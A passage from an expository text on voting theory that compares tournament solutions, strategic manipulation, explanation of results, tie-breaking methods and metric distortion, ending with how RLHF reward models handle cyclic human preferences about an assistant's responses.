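Tournaments based on people's rankings differ from coin-toss tournaments because an option's results are related to one another. Even if every voter's ranking is random, an option that happens to rank high with many voters will tend to win many of its comparisons. Seedig simulated 51 voters and up to 30 options under several models. In one, all rankings were equally likely. In another, voters and options were points on a plane, and voters preferred the nearer options. In others, voters' rankings tended to resemble one another.

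In all the reasonable versions of these models with ten or more options, every rule except the top cycle discarded at least three quarters of the menu on average. The top cycle did little better than a rule that picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise keeps everything. The rest fell into four groups, from least to most selective:

1. the uncovered set and the Banks set
2. the repeated uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the tournament equilibrium set
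3. the bipartisan set
4. the Copeland, Slater and Markov sets, with the Markov set almost always down to one option

Seedig concluded that a group should choose between these rules by their properties, since all but the top cycle narrow the choice to a similar degree. However, the averages somewhat overstate how much the rules narrow the choice when preferences cycle, because they include many simulated votes with a Condorcet winner. In those votes, every rule returns one option and the group doesn't need a tournament solution.

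Data from actual votes agree with the simulations. PrefLib, a public library of preference data, held 354 tournaments when Seedig examined it, and all but nine had a Condorcet winner. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, even with 242 options.

### How often there is no Condorcet winner

Several recent studies have measured how often no option beats all the others. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines ranked ballots from American, Scottish and Australian elections. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) gives figures for polls on two websites where anyone can set one up, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) and Stable Voting. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys from 59 countries in which people rated parties or presidential candidates, and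 derives each person's ranking from the ratings.

| Votes | Number | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| National elections, from surveys | 253 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Stable Voting polls | 974 | 205 | 21% |
| CIVS polls | 22,477 | 6,050 | 27% |

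The only national case, Peru's 2011 presidential election, is doubtful because the cycle disappears when the survey answers are weighted to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

The polls differ greatly from the elections, but not every poll in the last column of counts contains a cycle. A tie for first place also leaves a group without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common in small groups. Ten people choosing at random between two options tie about a quarter of the time, and the average Stable Voting poll had fewer than nine voters. The CIVS polls were larger, with about 27 voters on average, but they also had nearly ten options each, which creates more opportunities for cycles. The shares of 21 and 27 percent are therefore upper limits on how often these groups faced a cycle at the top.

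Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles in national elections to the left–right scale. People mostly like parties less the further away they are on the scale, so few rank the middle one of three parties last, and a cycle needs more disagreement than that. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 of the 938 people surveyed, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only about 5 percent of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the only order that favors both reversals, so a different sample would almost never have contained enough of them.

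The assistant's public has no such middle option, because the survey of positions, the question and the verdict each come last for one of the three groups. How far the election figures apply to a new kind of choice therefore depends on whether people place its options on a common scale.

The cycles that do occur in real elections tend to be small. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. All three beat the other two candidates by thousands of votes. In a 2022 race for an Oakland school board seat, the three candidates formed a cycle with margins of 299, 557 and 46 votes. In both elections, every rule in this section's first table returns the same set, the three members of the cycle.

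## Duplicate options, strategic voting and explaining the result

When the rules disagree, a group can compare how well each one handles several versions of the same option, misreported preferences, and the need to explain the result to people who dislike it.

### Three versions of one verdict

Suppose the developers replace the verdict (d) with three nearly identical versions, d1, d2 and d3. Each group ranks them where it used to rank d. The first group's order is d1, d2, d3, the second's is d2, d3, d1, and the third's is d3, d1, d2. So d1 beats d2, d2 beats d3, and d3 beats d1, while each version has the same results as d against every other option.

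| Option | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 4 |
| d, or each version of it | 2 | 3 |
| e | 1 | 1 |

Copeland's rule used to return only the survey of positions (a). It now returns b and c, although nobody has changed their mind about the survey, because b and c both beat the verdict and the rule now counts that win three times. Someone who wants the assistant to ask a question (b) could therefore help b by proposing more verdicts.

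The Slater and Markov sets both switch from a to b. All three versions of the verdict (d1, d2 and d3) beat a, so any ranking with a on top now contradicts at least five results, while the ranking b, c, d1, d2, d3, a, e contradicts only four.

The bipartisan set keeps a, b and all three versions of d. Its mixture still gives a and b one third each, and it splits the remaining third equally among the versions of d. The minimal covering set contains the same five options, while the uncovered set and the Banks set also keep c, as before.

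### Which rules withstand exact duplicates

The uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set, the minimal extending set and the tournament equilibrium set are all composition-consistent. For the uncovered set, this is because an outsider that covers one version of the verdict beats all the versions and everything outside the group that they beat, so it covers them all. One version covers another on the full menu exactly when it does so within the group, because both have the same results against options outside it. Adding versions also doesn't change whether one outsider covers another.

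The top cycle is composition-consistent only in a weak sense. Exact duplicates never change which groups it keeps, but it may keep inferior members of those groups. In the earlier cycle of a, b and d, where a1 and a2 are two wordings of the survey, a1 beats a2. A composition-consistent rule drops a2, but the top cycle keeps it because a2 beats b, b beats d, and d beats a1.

Weak composition-consistency, as usually defined, requires only that changing the results within a group never affects which outsiders win or whether any member of the group wins. Slater's rule meets this condition, even though tripling the verdict changed its choice from a to b. Copeland's rule fails even this condition, because if d1 beat both d2 and d3, it would have four wins and join b and c in the choice set.

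A rule can also satisfy a condition on tournaments but fail it once options can tie. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, compared two extensions of the uncovered set. The first uses Gillies covering, under which x must beat y to exclude it. Fishburn's version drops that requirement and excludes y whenever every option that beats x also beats y, and at least one option beats y but not x.

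Suppose x and y are the only options and they tie, so Fishburn's and Gillies's rules both return x and y. Now suppose x is replaced by three versions that beat one another in a cycle and each tie with y. Nothing beats y, but each version of x loses to another version. Fishburn's rule therefore excludes all three and returns only y, so duplicating x has eliminated it. Gillies's rule keeps all four options because y does not beat any version of x. Berker and colleagues proved that Gillies's rule is composition-consistent even with ties. Because an even number of voters can produce ties, a group with an even number should check which definition it uses.

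They also offer a repair for rules that fail. It groups options as duplicates if every voter ranks them next to one another, applies the rule to the groups, and then applies it again within each winning group. For the assistant, repaired Copeland treats the three verdicts as one option and returns a again. The repair preserves a rule's ability to name a single winner but can destroy monotonicity, because a change in one person's ranking can break up a group.

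### Near-duplicates are harder

These guarantees cover options with identical results against everything else, but real duplicates rarely match so exactly. Halpern and colleagues point out that answers sampled from a language model tend to cluster around a few ideas, with many paraphrases of each. Developers can merge exact copies before asking people to compare answers, but people may judge paraphrases slightly differently.

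Even a composition-consistent method can then give a very different result. Take the earlier cycle among 100 people, where x beats y by 80 to 20, y beats z by 65 to 35, and z beats x by 51 to 49. The maximal lottery gave x a probability of about 33 percent. Now add x′, a rewording of x. Everyone ranks x′ next to x except two people, who rank x′ just above z and x just below z. Suppose also that x beats x′ by 51 to 49.

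Because of those two people, x′ beats z by 51 to 49. Now x, x′ and z form a cycle with equal margins, and y loses to an even mixture of them, so the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. Together, the two versions of x have twice the probability that x had alone, whereas an exact copy would have left the combined probability unchanged.

The sets change too. Every tournament solution had to return x, y and z from the original cycle. Now x′ covers y, so y drops out of the uncovered set and all its refinements. This result is defensible because x′ beats z and x does not. But a two-vote difference between paraphrases has decided whether y is acceptable. Merging paraphrases beforehand would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which differences in wording matter.

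### When would a voter prefer one set to another?

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule always picks exactly one winner and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Tournament solutions return sets, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. To ask whether a voter can manipulate them, we first need to define when a voter prefers one set to another.

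Under Jerry Kelly's cautious definition, a voter prefers set X to a different set Y if every option in X is at least as good for that voter as every option in Y. This suits voters who have no idea how someone will pick the final option from the set.

Peter Fishburn's definition allows more comparisons. A voter prefers X to Y if two conditions hold:

- Every option that is in X but not in Y is better than everything in Y.
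- Everything in X is better than every option that is in Y but not in X.

This suits voters who expect a chair to pick the final option but do not know the chair's ranking.

Someone in the assistant's second group ranks the options d, a, e, b, c. By Fishburn's definition, this person prefers {a, b, d} to {a, b, c, d}, because the only difference is that the first set leaves out c, their least favourite. Kelly's definition does not rank these two sets, because the person likes d, which is in the second set, more than b, which is in the first.

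A rule passes Kelly's or Fishburn's test if no voter can get a set they prefer, in that test's sense, by submitting a false ranking. Every improvement in Kelly's sense is also one in Fishburn's, so Fishburn's test is harder to pass.

### Why rules with a single winner fail Kelly's test

Suppose each of the assistant's three groups is one person. Copeland's rule, Slater's rule and the Markov set all choose a alone. The third person, whose true ranking is c, e, b, d, a, likes a least. If this person claims to like d most, d beats every other option and all three rules choose it. The third person then gets the verdict (d) instead of the survey (a), which is an improvement even in Kelly's sense.

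The same trick defeats any tournament solution that picks only the Condorcet winner when there is one but sometimes picks a single option when there isn't. Suppose the rule picks only a, although d beats a. We can find an electorate that produces the same majority results and meets two further conditions:

- One voter ranks the options that beat d first, then d, then a, then the rest.
- Each option that beats d does so by a single vote.

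If that voter moves d to the top, d wins all those close comparisons and becomes the Condorcet winner. The voter prefers d to a, and so benefits from lying.

Plurality voting and Borda's point system fail Kelly's test as well. A rule that wants to pass must therefore give up some decisiveness.

### Why monotonic and stable rules pass

Brandt (2010) proved in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* that every monotonic and stable rule passes Kelly's test when voters rank the options strictly. The first step is to show that lowering a rejected option in a voter's ranking never changes the choice set. By monotonicity, the option stays rejected, because if lowering it got it chosen, raising it back would keep it chosen. By stability, removing the rejected option wouldn't change the choice set, and lowering it doesn't change how the voter ranks the other options.

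Suppose a voter lies, which changes the result from Y to X, and the voter prefers X to Y in Kelly's sense. Let m be the voter's least favourite option in X. We construct a third ranking with m and everything the voter truly prefers to m at the top, in the order of the false ranking, and the remaining options below them in their true order.

1. Compare this ranking with the true one. Only the upper part has changed. It contains no member of Y except possibly m, which was at the bottom of that part and can only have risen. Every change therefore lowers an option outside Y, and the rule still returns Y.
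2. Compare it with the false one. All of X is in the upper part, whose internal order is the same. Every change lowers an option outside X, so the rule still returns X.

Such a lie is impossible because the rule cannot return both sets from the same rankings. This proof applies to the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, and Brandt notes that it extends to groups of voters who coordinate their lies. He also shows that voters cannot gain by abstaining under these rules. By contrast, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that voters can sometimes gain by abstaining under any single-winner rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

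The uncovered set is not stable, but nobody can improve it in Kelly's sense by lying. If a lie did improve it, every option in the new set would be at least as good for the liar as every option in the old one. The same would be true of the minimal covering sets inside them. Since nobody can improve the minimal covering set by lying, both minimal covering sets would have to consist of the same single option. That option would be a Condorcet winner before and after the lie, so the uncovered set would not have changed either.

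### The Banks set under Kelly's test

Whether the Banks set passes Kelly's test was an open question in 2016, and in general it still appears to be. The argument for the uncovered set would extend to the Banks set if the Banks set always contained the options chosen by some rule known to pass. The bipartisan set cannot be that rule, because *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* gives a 36-option tournament in which the two sets share no option. This rules out one way of proving that the Banks set passes, but it does not show that anyone can manipulate the Banks set.

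Earlier results imply that the Banks set passes Kelly's test on menus of up to 14 options. Schwartz's conjecture holds on those menus, so the tournament equilibrium set is monotonic and stable there and therefore passes the test. That set always lies inside the Banks set and returns a single option only when there is a Condorcet winner, so the Banks set passes too, by the argument used for the uncovered set. This argument doesn't extend to larger menus, because Brandt reports that voters can manipulate both the tournament equilibrium set and the minimal extending set there, in Kelly's sense.

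### What Kelly's test leaves out

Passing Kelly's test is a modest guarantee, because voters often know something about how the group will make the final choice, and the test doesn't rule out lies that exploit this knowledge. Suppose the group applies the minimal covering set and then picks one of the remaining options at random, with equal chances. If the third person tells the truth, a, b and d each have a one-third chance. If they claim to like d most, d is certain to be chosen. This person ranks b above d and d above a, so they benefit from lying if they value d at more than the average of a and b.

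The guarantee also requires strict rankings. Brandt proved that if voters may be indifferent, no rule that picks only the Condorcet winner when there is one can offer this guarantee with three or more options. The proof for three options uses nine voters. For each option, two voters rank it last and are indifferent between the other two. The remaining three voters rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y.

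The rule must choose at least one option, and since the options are symmetric, we can suppose it chooses y, perhaps among others. Two voters dislike only y. If one of them claims to prefer x to z and y drops out of the choice set, that voter has gained. If y stays, the second voter can make the same claim. Then x beats y by 4 to 3 and z by 5 to 4, so the rule must choose x alone, and the second voter has gained. In either case, a voter gains by pretending to prefer one of two options they like equally.

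*On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) shows that when voters can be indifferent between options, using more information than the majority results does not help much. Even a rule that can use how many people prefer each option to each other option is Kelly-strategyproof only if it is very indecisive. If it never returns a Pareto-dominated option, it must return at least one of each voter's favourites. This limit matters for the assistant because people who compare AI responses may well be indifferent between some of them.

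### Only the top cycle passes Fishburn's test

The uncovered set fails Fishburn's test in the assistant example. Suppose again that each group is one person. The second person's true ranking is d, a, e, b, c. If they swap e and b, then b beats e. Option b now beats c, d and e, so it covers c. The uncovered set shrinks from a, b, c and d to a, b and d, which removes the second person's least favourite option. The same lie works against the Banks set.

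No tournament solution that avoids Pareto-dominated options can pass this test when the menu has five or more options. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved this by translating the question of whether such a rule exists into a logical formula, which a computer program showed has no solution. The result also rules out the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. Brandt and Lederer note that the uncovered set passes on menus of up to four options, so the two requirements are compatible there.

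The top cycle does pass. Suppose a voter's lie changes it from Y to X, and the voter prefers X in Fishburn's sense.

- If X lies inside Y, the voter truly prefers everything in X to the options the lie removed. Going back to the true ranking can therefore only strengthen X against those options. X beat them after the lie, so it also beats them when the voter is honest. X was then already a dominant set, and Y was not the smallest one.
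- If X contains new options, the voter already ranked them above everything in Y, so the lie cannot have helped them against Y. The options in Y still beat the new ones. X is dominant after the lie, so it must contain all of Y. But then Y is a smaller dominant set than X, which is impossible.

Brandt and Lederer proved that a rule based on majority margins can pass Fishburn's test only if it returns a dominant set and ignores the size of the margins. The theorem assumes that the rule treats options equally, that each option can win alone, and that duplicating the whole electorate does not change the result. The top cycle is the smallest dominant set, so it is the most selective rule of this kind.

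A group with the full rankings can do better, because removing the Pareto-dominated options before taking the top cycle also passes Fishburn's test, although removing them afterwards does not.

The top cycle keeps all five options, so passing Fishburn's test is a weak reason to prefer it for the assistant. The second person's lie also requires good knowledge of how others will vote, which members of a large public are unlikely to have.

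### Proving that an option won

Even if a group publishes every comparison, few people will apply the rule themselves. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, looked for the smallest set of comparisons that guarantees an option's place in the choice set, however the other comparisons turn out.

Proving that an option is in the uncovered set takes one comparison fewer than there are options. Four comparisons prove that the assistant may decline (c), because c beats d and e, d beats a, and e beats b, which puts every other option within two steps of c. A proof for the top cycle takes the same number of comparisons but can use longer chains.

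Copeland's rule may need far more comparisons, because a proof must also show that no rival has more wins. In the assistant's case, four happen to be enough: a beats b, c and e, and b beats d. Option a then has three wins, and every other option has at least one loss, so none can have more than three wins. With 100 options and a close contest, the shortest proof can require 4,851 of the 4,950 comparisons.

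Finding a shortest proof is fast for these three rules but NP-complete for a version of the uncovered set based on vote counts, in which x covers y if x receives at least as many votes against every option as y does.

### Proving that an option lost

People usually want an explanation most when their favourite has lost. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) studied the smallest set of comparisons that guarantees an option will be excluded.

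Proving that an option is outside the uncovered set takes one comparison fewer than there are options. With five options, four results are enough to exclude pointing to sources (e): a beats both e and b, and c and d beat e. Option e can then beat only b, which a also beats, so a covers e. Proving that an option is outside the top cycle requires showing that every option in some group beats every option outside the group, including the excluded one. With 100 options, that can take 2,500 comparisons.

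Under Copeland's rule, a proof never needs more comparisons than there are options. Three defeats are enough to exclude e, because they leave it with at most one win, and some option always has at least two, the average. Contet and colleagues conjecture that the shortest proof for this rule can always be found quickly, but the question is still open.

The shortest proof is not always the best explanation. Supporters of d can understand a five-comparison proof that d does not have the most wins: a has three wins, while d loses to b and c and so has at most two. A shorter proof uses only four comparisons, in which b and c beat d, and a and c beat e. Options d and e can then have at most three wins between them, so a, b and c share at least seven of the ten wins, and one of them must have at least three. Few people would find this proof more convincing.

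Neither paper covers the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set, but for the assistant, seven comparisons establish the whole result under both rules:

- a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a.
- a and b beat c.
- a and d beat e.

These results make a, b and d a covering set whatever the other three results are. Neither rule can narrow the set further because a, b and d form a cycle. If a rule is monotonic and stable, a proof of its choice on any menu can leave out comparisons between two rejected options, since they cannot change the choice.

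A suitable cycle-free group proves that an option belongs to the Banks set, but because membership is NP-complete, there is probably no short proof in general that an option doesn't belong. The number of comparisons doesn't measure this difficulty, because people may have all the results and still be unable to check the conclusion.

### The rules side by side

The last two columns give the largest number of comparisons that a shortest proof can need on a menu of 100 options. A dash means that neither paper covers the rule.

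| Rule | Composition-consistent | Passes Kelly's test | Passes Fishburn's test | Proof of winning | Proof of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Weakly | Yes | Yes | 99 | 2,500 |
| Uncovered set | Yes | Yes | Only up to 4 options | 99 | 99 |
| Banks set | Yes | Yes up to 14 options, otherwise open | Only up to 4 options | – | – |
| Minimal covering set | Yes | Yes | Only up to 4 options | – | – |
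| Bipartisan set | Yes | Yes | Only up to 4 options | – | – |
| Minimal extending set | Yes | Not on all menus | Only up to 4 options | – | – |
| Tournament equilibrium set | Yes | Not on all menus | Only up to 4 options | – | – |
| Copeland set | No | No | No | 4,851 | 100 |
| Slater set | Weakly | No | No | – | – |
| Markov set | No | No | No | – | – |

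## Getting from several surviving options to one decision

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set leave the assistant with three options: surveying the positions (a), asking a question (b) and giving a verdict (d). Each beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so their wins against each other don't settle which to choose. The developers can decide by comparing the sizes of the majorities, by checking how securely each option keeps its place when all the original options are considered, or by drawing at random.

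In the original example, the size of the majorities doesn't help because every win is two to one. Suppose the three groups keep their rankings but make up 25, 40 and 35 percent of the public. Any two groups still form a majority, so every comparison has the same winner as before, and a, b and d still survive. But d now beats a by 75 to 25, a beats b by 65 to 35, and b beats d by 60 to 40.

### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

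*Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majority results from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted. Here it accepts d over a and then a over b. It skips b over d because that would complete the cycle, so d comes first.

*Schulze's method* compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. Option d beats a and a beats b, and the narrower of those two wins is 65 to 35. That chain is stronger than b's direct 60 to 40 win over d, so d ranks above b. Option d also ranks above a, because any chain from a to d must include b's 60 to 40 win.

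In any three-option cycle, both methods pick the option with the narrowest defeat. For the assistant, this means picking the favourite of the largest group. Among a, b and d, the first group likes a best, the second likes d and the third likes b. Each favourite is defeated only by the other two groups combined. The second group is the largest, so d's defeat is the narrowest.

With four options, the two methods can disagree. Suppose the majority margins are as follows:

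| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| w | x by 4, y by 10 |
| x | y by 8, z by 2 |
| y | z by 6 |
| z | w by 12 |

Ranked pairs accepts z over w, w over y and x over y, skips y over z, accepts w over x, and skips x over z, so z comes first. Schulze's method picks x, because the chain x, y, z, w contains no win smaller than 6, while every chain back to x ends with w's win over x, which is by only 4.

That chain runs through y, which the minimal covering set excludes because x covers it. If the group first narrows the options to w, x and z, Schulze's method also picks z. A group that doesn't want excluded options to affect the final choice should therefore exclude them before it looks at margins.

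### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas machine is an AI mediator that uses Schulze's method to help people agree on a statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in three steps:

1. Each person writes an opinion, and a language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
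2. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
3. Schulze's method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

The participants then rank several such statements and criticize the top-ranked one, and the machine revises it. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

Schulze's method suits this task because nearly identical drafts do not split the vote. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the machine uses rankings rather than strengths of preference. It is doubtful whether one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, and people could gain influence by exaggerating. They also acknowledge that the votes are only predictions, which may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, and that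 nothing in the machine ensures the drafts cover the group's range of views.

Margins are also a weak tie-breaker in a group of five. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the three wins in a three-way cycle, so the wins have at most ten votes in total. Each win needs at least three votes, so at least two must be 3 to 2. At least two options therefore tie for the narrowest defeat, and Schulze's method leaves them tied.

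### Covering that takes account of margins

Margins can also be used earlier, to decide which options survive. Holliday describes two versions of covering that use them. In the first, x covers y if x beats y and also beats every option that y beats, by at least as large a margin as y does. In the second, x covers y if x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other option, including those that defeat y.

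Both versions are harder to satisfy than ordinary covering, so they exclude fewer options. They can't separate a, b and d, since none of these covers another even in the ordinary sense. With the unequal groups, they also let pointing to sources (e) back in. Option e beats b by 75 to 25, while a beats b by only 65 to 35, so a no longer covers e.

### A simple rule for four or five candidates

Holliday's rule picks the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by the smallest single loss. With four candidates and no two margins equal, it is the only margin-based rule that meets five conditions. The central condition concerns how close a candidate is to being a Condorcet winner. If x could become one by improving a single margin by some number of votes, and y could not even by improving all its margins by that number, then y must not be the only winner.

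This condition does not settle whether one large defeat is worse than two small ones. With the unequal groups, a loses only to d, by 50 percentage points, while d loses to both b and c, by 20 points each. Holliday's rule chooses a because it has three wins, although 75 percent of the public prefer d to a. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method choose d both from the full menu and from the menu of a, b and d.

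Holliday extends the result to five candidates by adding a condition and replacing the closeness condition. The added condition is that a newcomer who loses to the existing winner must not cause a third candidate to win. The new closeness condition favours the candidate nearest to having more wins than anyone else, and Holliday admits that it assumes such a candidate should win. The theorem therefore does not refute the view that a's wins over c and e should not count.

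Parsons and Hutchinson (2025), in *Reform for Realists*, argue that Condorcet methods are not ready for elections to public office. They recommend studying these methods in private organizations first and then in towns, because real voters and candidates may not behave as the theory assumes.

### How many results would have to change?

An option's *margin of victory* is the smallest number of majority results, not votes, that must be reversed before it drops out of the choice set. In *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020), Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong studied how well this measure separates the winners under several rules.

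For the uncovered set, an option's margin of victory is the smallest total in its row of the earlier table of one-step and two-step routes. An option drops out when it can no longer reach some rival within two steps. No two of its routes to that rival share a result, so removing them all takes one reversal per route. The margin is two for a and one for b, c and d. For example, b drops out if d beats it, because b's only route to a runs through d. Excluding a takes two reversals, such as making both b and c lose to d.

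The assistant should survey the positions under both this measure and Copeland's rule, but the two do not always agree. Brill and colleagues give a nine-option example in which an option with three wins has a margin of two, while an option with four wins has a margin of only one. An option's margin is never smaller than that of an option it covers.

The experiments used six random models and menus of 5 to 30 options, with 100 tournaments for each combination of model and menu size. For the uncovered set, the number of options with the largest margin averaged about two in the models where chance or random errors decided the comparisons, and about 1.4 in the three models where 51 voters each had a consistent ranking. Neither average grew with menu size. For the top cycle, a single option had the largest margin in about 73 percent of cases, but in the rest many options usually shared it.

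The measure therefore separates winners about as sharply as counting wins does and, like counting wins, depends on which other options are available. Option a leads only because c and e are included. Among a, b and d alone, each has a margin of one. Reversing a result of 51 to 49 also counts the same as reversing one of 99 to 1, although the first is far more likely to happen by accident.

### An even draw or a maximal lottery

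If the developers draw at random, they must choose the probabilities. In the original example, an even draw between a, b and d is also the maximal lottery. With groups of 25, 40 and 35 percent, choosing d outright beats the even draw by an average of 10 percentage points.

The maximal lottery over a, b and d gives them probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. Over the full menu, it gives a 1/17, b 5/17, c 2/17, d 6/17 and e 3/17. Option a, which has the most wins, is now the least likely, and e has a chance of about 18 percent even though every rule stricter than the top cycle rejected it. The developers could exclude c and e by first narrowing the menu to a, b and d, but they would lose the guarantee that no option on the full menu beats the lottery, because e would beat it by an average of 10 points.

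An even draw is easier to explain but sensitive to duplicates. If three of the five options on the list were versions of the verdict, it would choose a verdict three fifths of the time. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, study a compromise in which the organizers publish a short list, which may repeat options, and draw evenly from it. A list of ten entries containing option a twice, b five times and d three times would reproduce the 20–50–30 lottery exactly. A short list also addresses people's unease about lotteries that can select options most of them find unacceptable.

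### Is it fair to leave the choice to chance?

The main objection to a random draw is that it treats people differently when nothing about them justifies it. For example, two users could ask the same question for the same reason, and one would get a verdict while the other got a survey of the positions.

But any fixed choice overrules the same majority every time. If the assistant always surveys the positions, it overrules the two thirds of the public who prefer a verdict. In the original example, the first group always gets its favourite of the three surviving options and the third group always gets its least favourite. Under an even draw, each group gets its first, second and last choice equally often. The draw still overrules a majority whatever it picks, but not always the same one. It therefore treats the groups equally, though unlike a fixed choice it treats individual users differently.

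Which consideration matters more depends on what the developers are choosing. If they are writing one policy for everyone, they can hold only one draw. All users get the same treatment, but the result overrides the same majority for as long as the policy lasts. The groups had equal chances before the draw, but that may not satisfy the group that lost.

An assistant that answers the question many thousands of times can apply the mixture directly, drawing one of the options at random each time with the mixture's probabilities. Cai and colleagues mention a Roman precedent, in which two consuls alternated as leader each month. But users can ask again. Under an even draw, someone who wants a verdict has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one if they ask five times. The developers could prevent this by drawing once for each user and keeping the result, but that would make the unequal treatment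 of users permanent.

Combining the surviving options in a single reply creates a new option, unlike picking one of them at random. For example, if the reply were a survey that ends with a question, the public would have to compare it with the other options.

### The worst case when preferences reflect distance

*Metric distortion* measures how bad a rule's choice can be compared with the best option. It represents people and options as points in a space and assumes that people prefer nearer options. The best option has the smallest average distance from the people. To find a rule's distortion, divide the average distance of its choice by that of the best option, and take the largest possible ratio over all arrangements that fit the information the rule uses. This doesn't require knowing the actual distances.

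A three-way cycle shows the risk of relying on wins alone. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, with x at −2, z at 0 and y at 2 on a line. Almost half of the people are at 0 and almost half are at 1. Everyone on the line prefers z to x. People at 0 are equally far from x and y, and people at 1 are equally far from y and z, so a few others can decide those two comparisons and complete the cycle. The average distances are about 0.5 for z, 1.5 for y and 2.5 for x.

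A rule that uses only the wins cannot identify x as the worst choice, five times as bad as z. If the rule picks y or z, we can rename the options so that its pick is the one at −2. An even draw is on average three times as bad as z, so here it gives better protection than any fixed way of choosing from the cycle.

Five is also the worst-case ratio for Copeland's rule and for the uncovered set. If a majority prefers x to y, people's average distance from x is at most three times their average distance from y. Each person in that majority is at least D/2 from y, where D is the distance between x and y, so the average distance from y is at least D/4. Choosing x instead adds nothing to the distance for anyone in the majority and at most D for each of the others. The average therefore rises by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average distance from y. An uncovered option other than the best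 one either beats the best option or beats an option that does. Applying the limit of three twice gives nine, but a closer count of the same distances lowers the limit to five.

*Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the current limits on distortion for rules that use the size of each majority and always pick one option. Researchers once conjectured that ranked pairs achieves a distortion of three, but later work disproved this. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) nearly settles the limit for rules that choose randomly based on full rankings. OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra supplied the main ideas of that paper's analysis.

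| Rule | Information used | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered set, any member | Wins | 5 |
| Copeland's rule | Wins | 5 |
| Best rule that picks one option | Margins | Between 3.1128 and 3.9312 |
| Maximal lottery | Margins | 3 on average |
| Best rule that picks one option | Full rankings | 3 |
| Best random rule | Full rankings | Between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

No random rule that uses only margins can achieve a lower distortion than the maximal lottery's 3. But a related lottery achieves 7/3, or about 2.33, using only how often voters rank each option first within each group of three.

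The figures for random rules are averages over the draw. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that any single option a maximal lottery might select has at most 8.124 times the cost of the best one, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one for the average. The average describes what the public as a whole experiences when an assistant draws afresh for each of many replies. If the developers instead draw one policy for everyone, the public bears the cost of whichever option is drawn.

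## How language-model training handles cyclic preferences

Developers who train a language model on people's comparisons are using a voting rule, even if they didn't choose it as one. For the assistant, the most common training method favours the survey of positions (a), as Copeland's rule does. A newer method treats training as a game and leads to an even mixture of a, b and d.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

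In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. They usually fit the scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(s(y) − s(x))), where s(x) and s(y) are the scores. The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 73 percent when x scores one point higher.

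No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because the scores would have to rise at every step and still return to where they started. The fitted scores must therefore contradict at least one majority. Halpern and colleagues show that, with complete data and a separate score for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers a given response to a randomly drawn one.

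The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. The average predicted chance rises with the score, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates, which are the Borda scores. Ernst Zermelo found the equality between the predicted and actual averages in 1929.

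For the assistant, two thirds of people prefer the winner in every pair, so we can add up the shares of people who prefer each option to each of the other four.

| Option | Sum of the four shares | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/3 | +0.27 |
| b, c and d | 2 each | 0 |
| e | 5/3 | −0.27 |

These scores predict that 57 percent of people prefer the survey (a) to the verdict (d), but the true figure is 33 percent. The model ranks this pair in the wrong order because the survey does well against b, c and e, and its single score has to fit all four comparisons.

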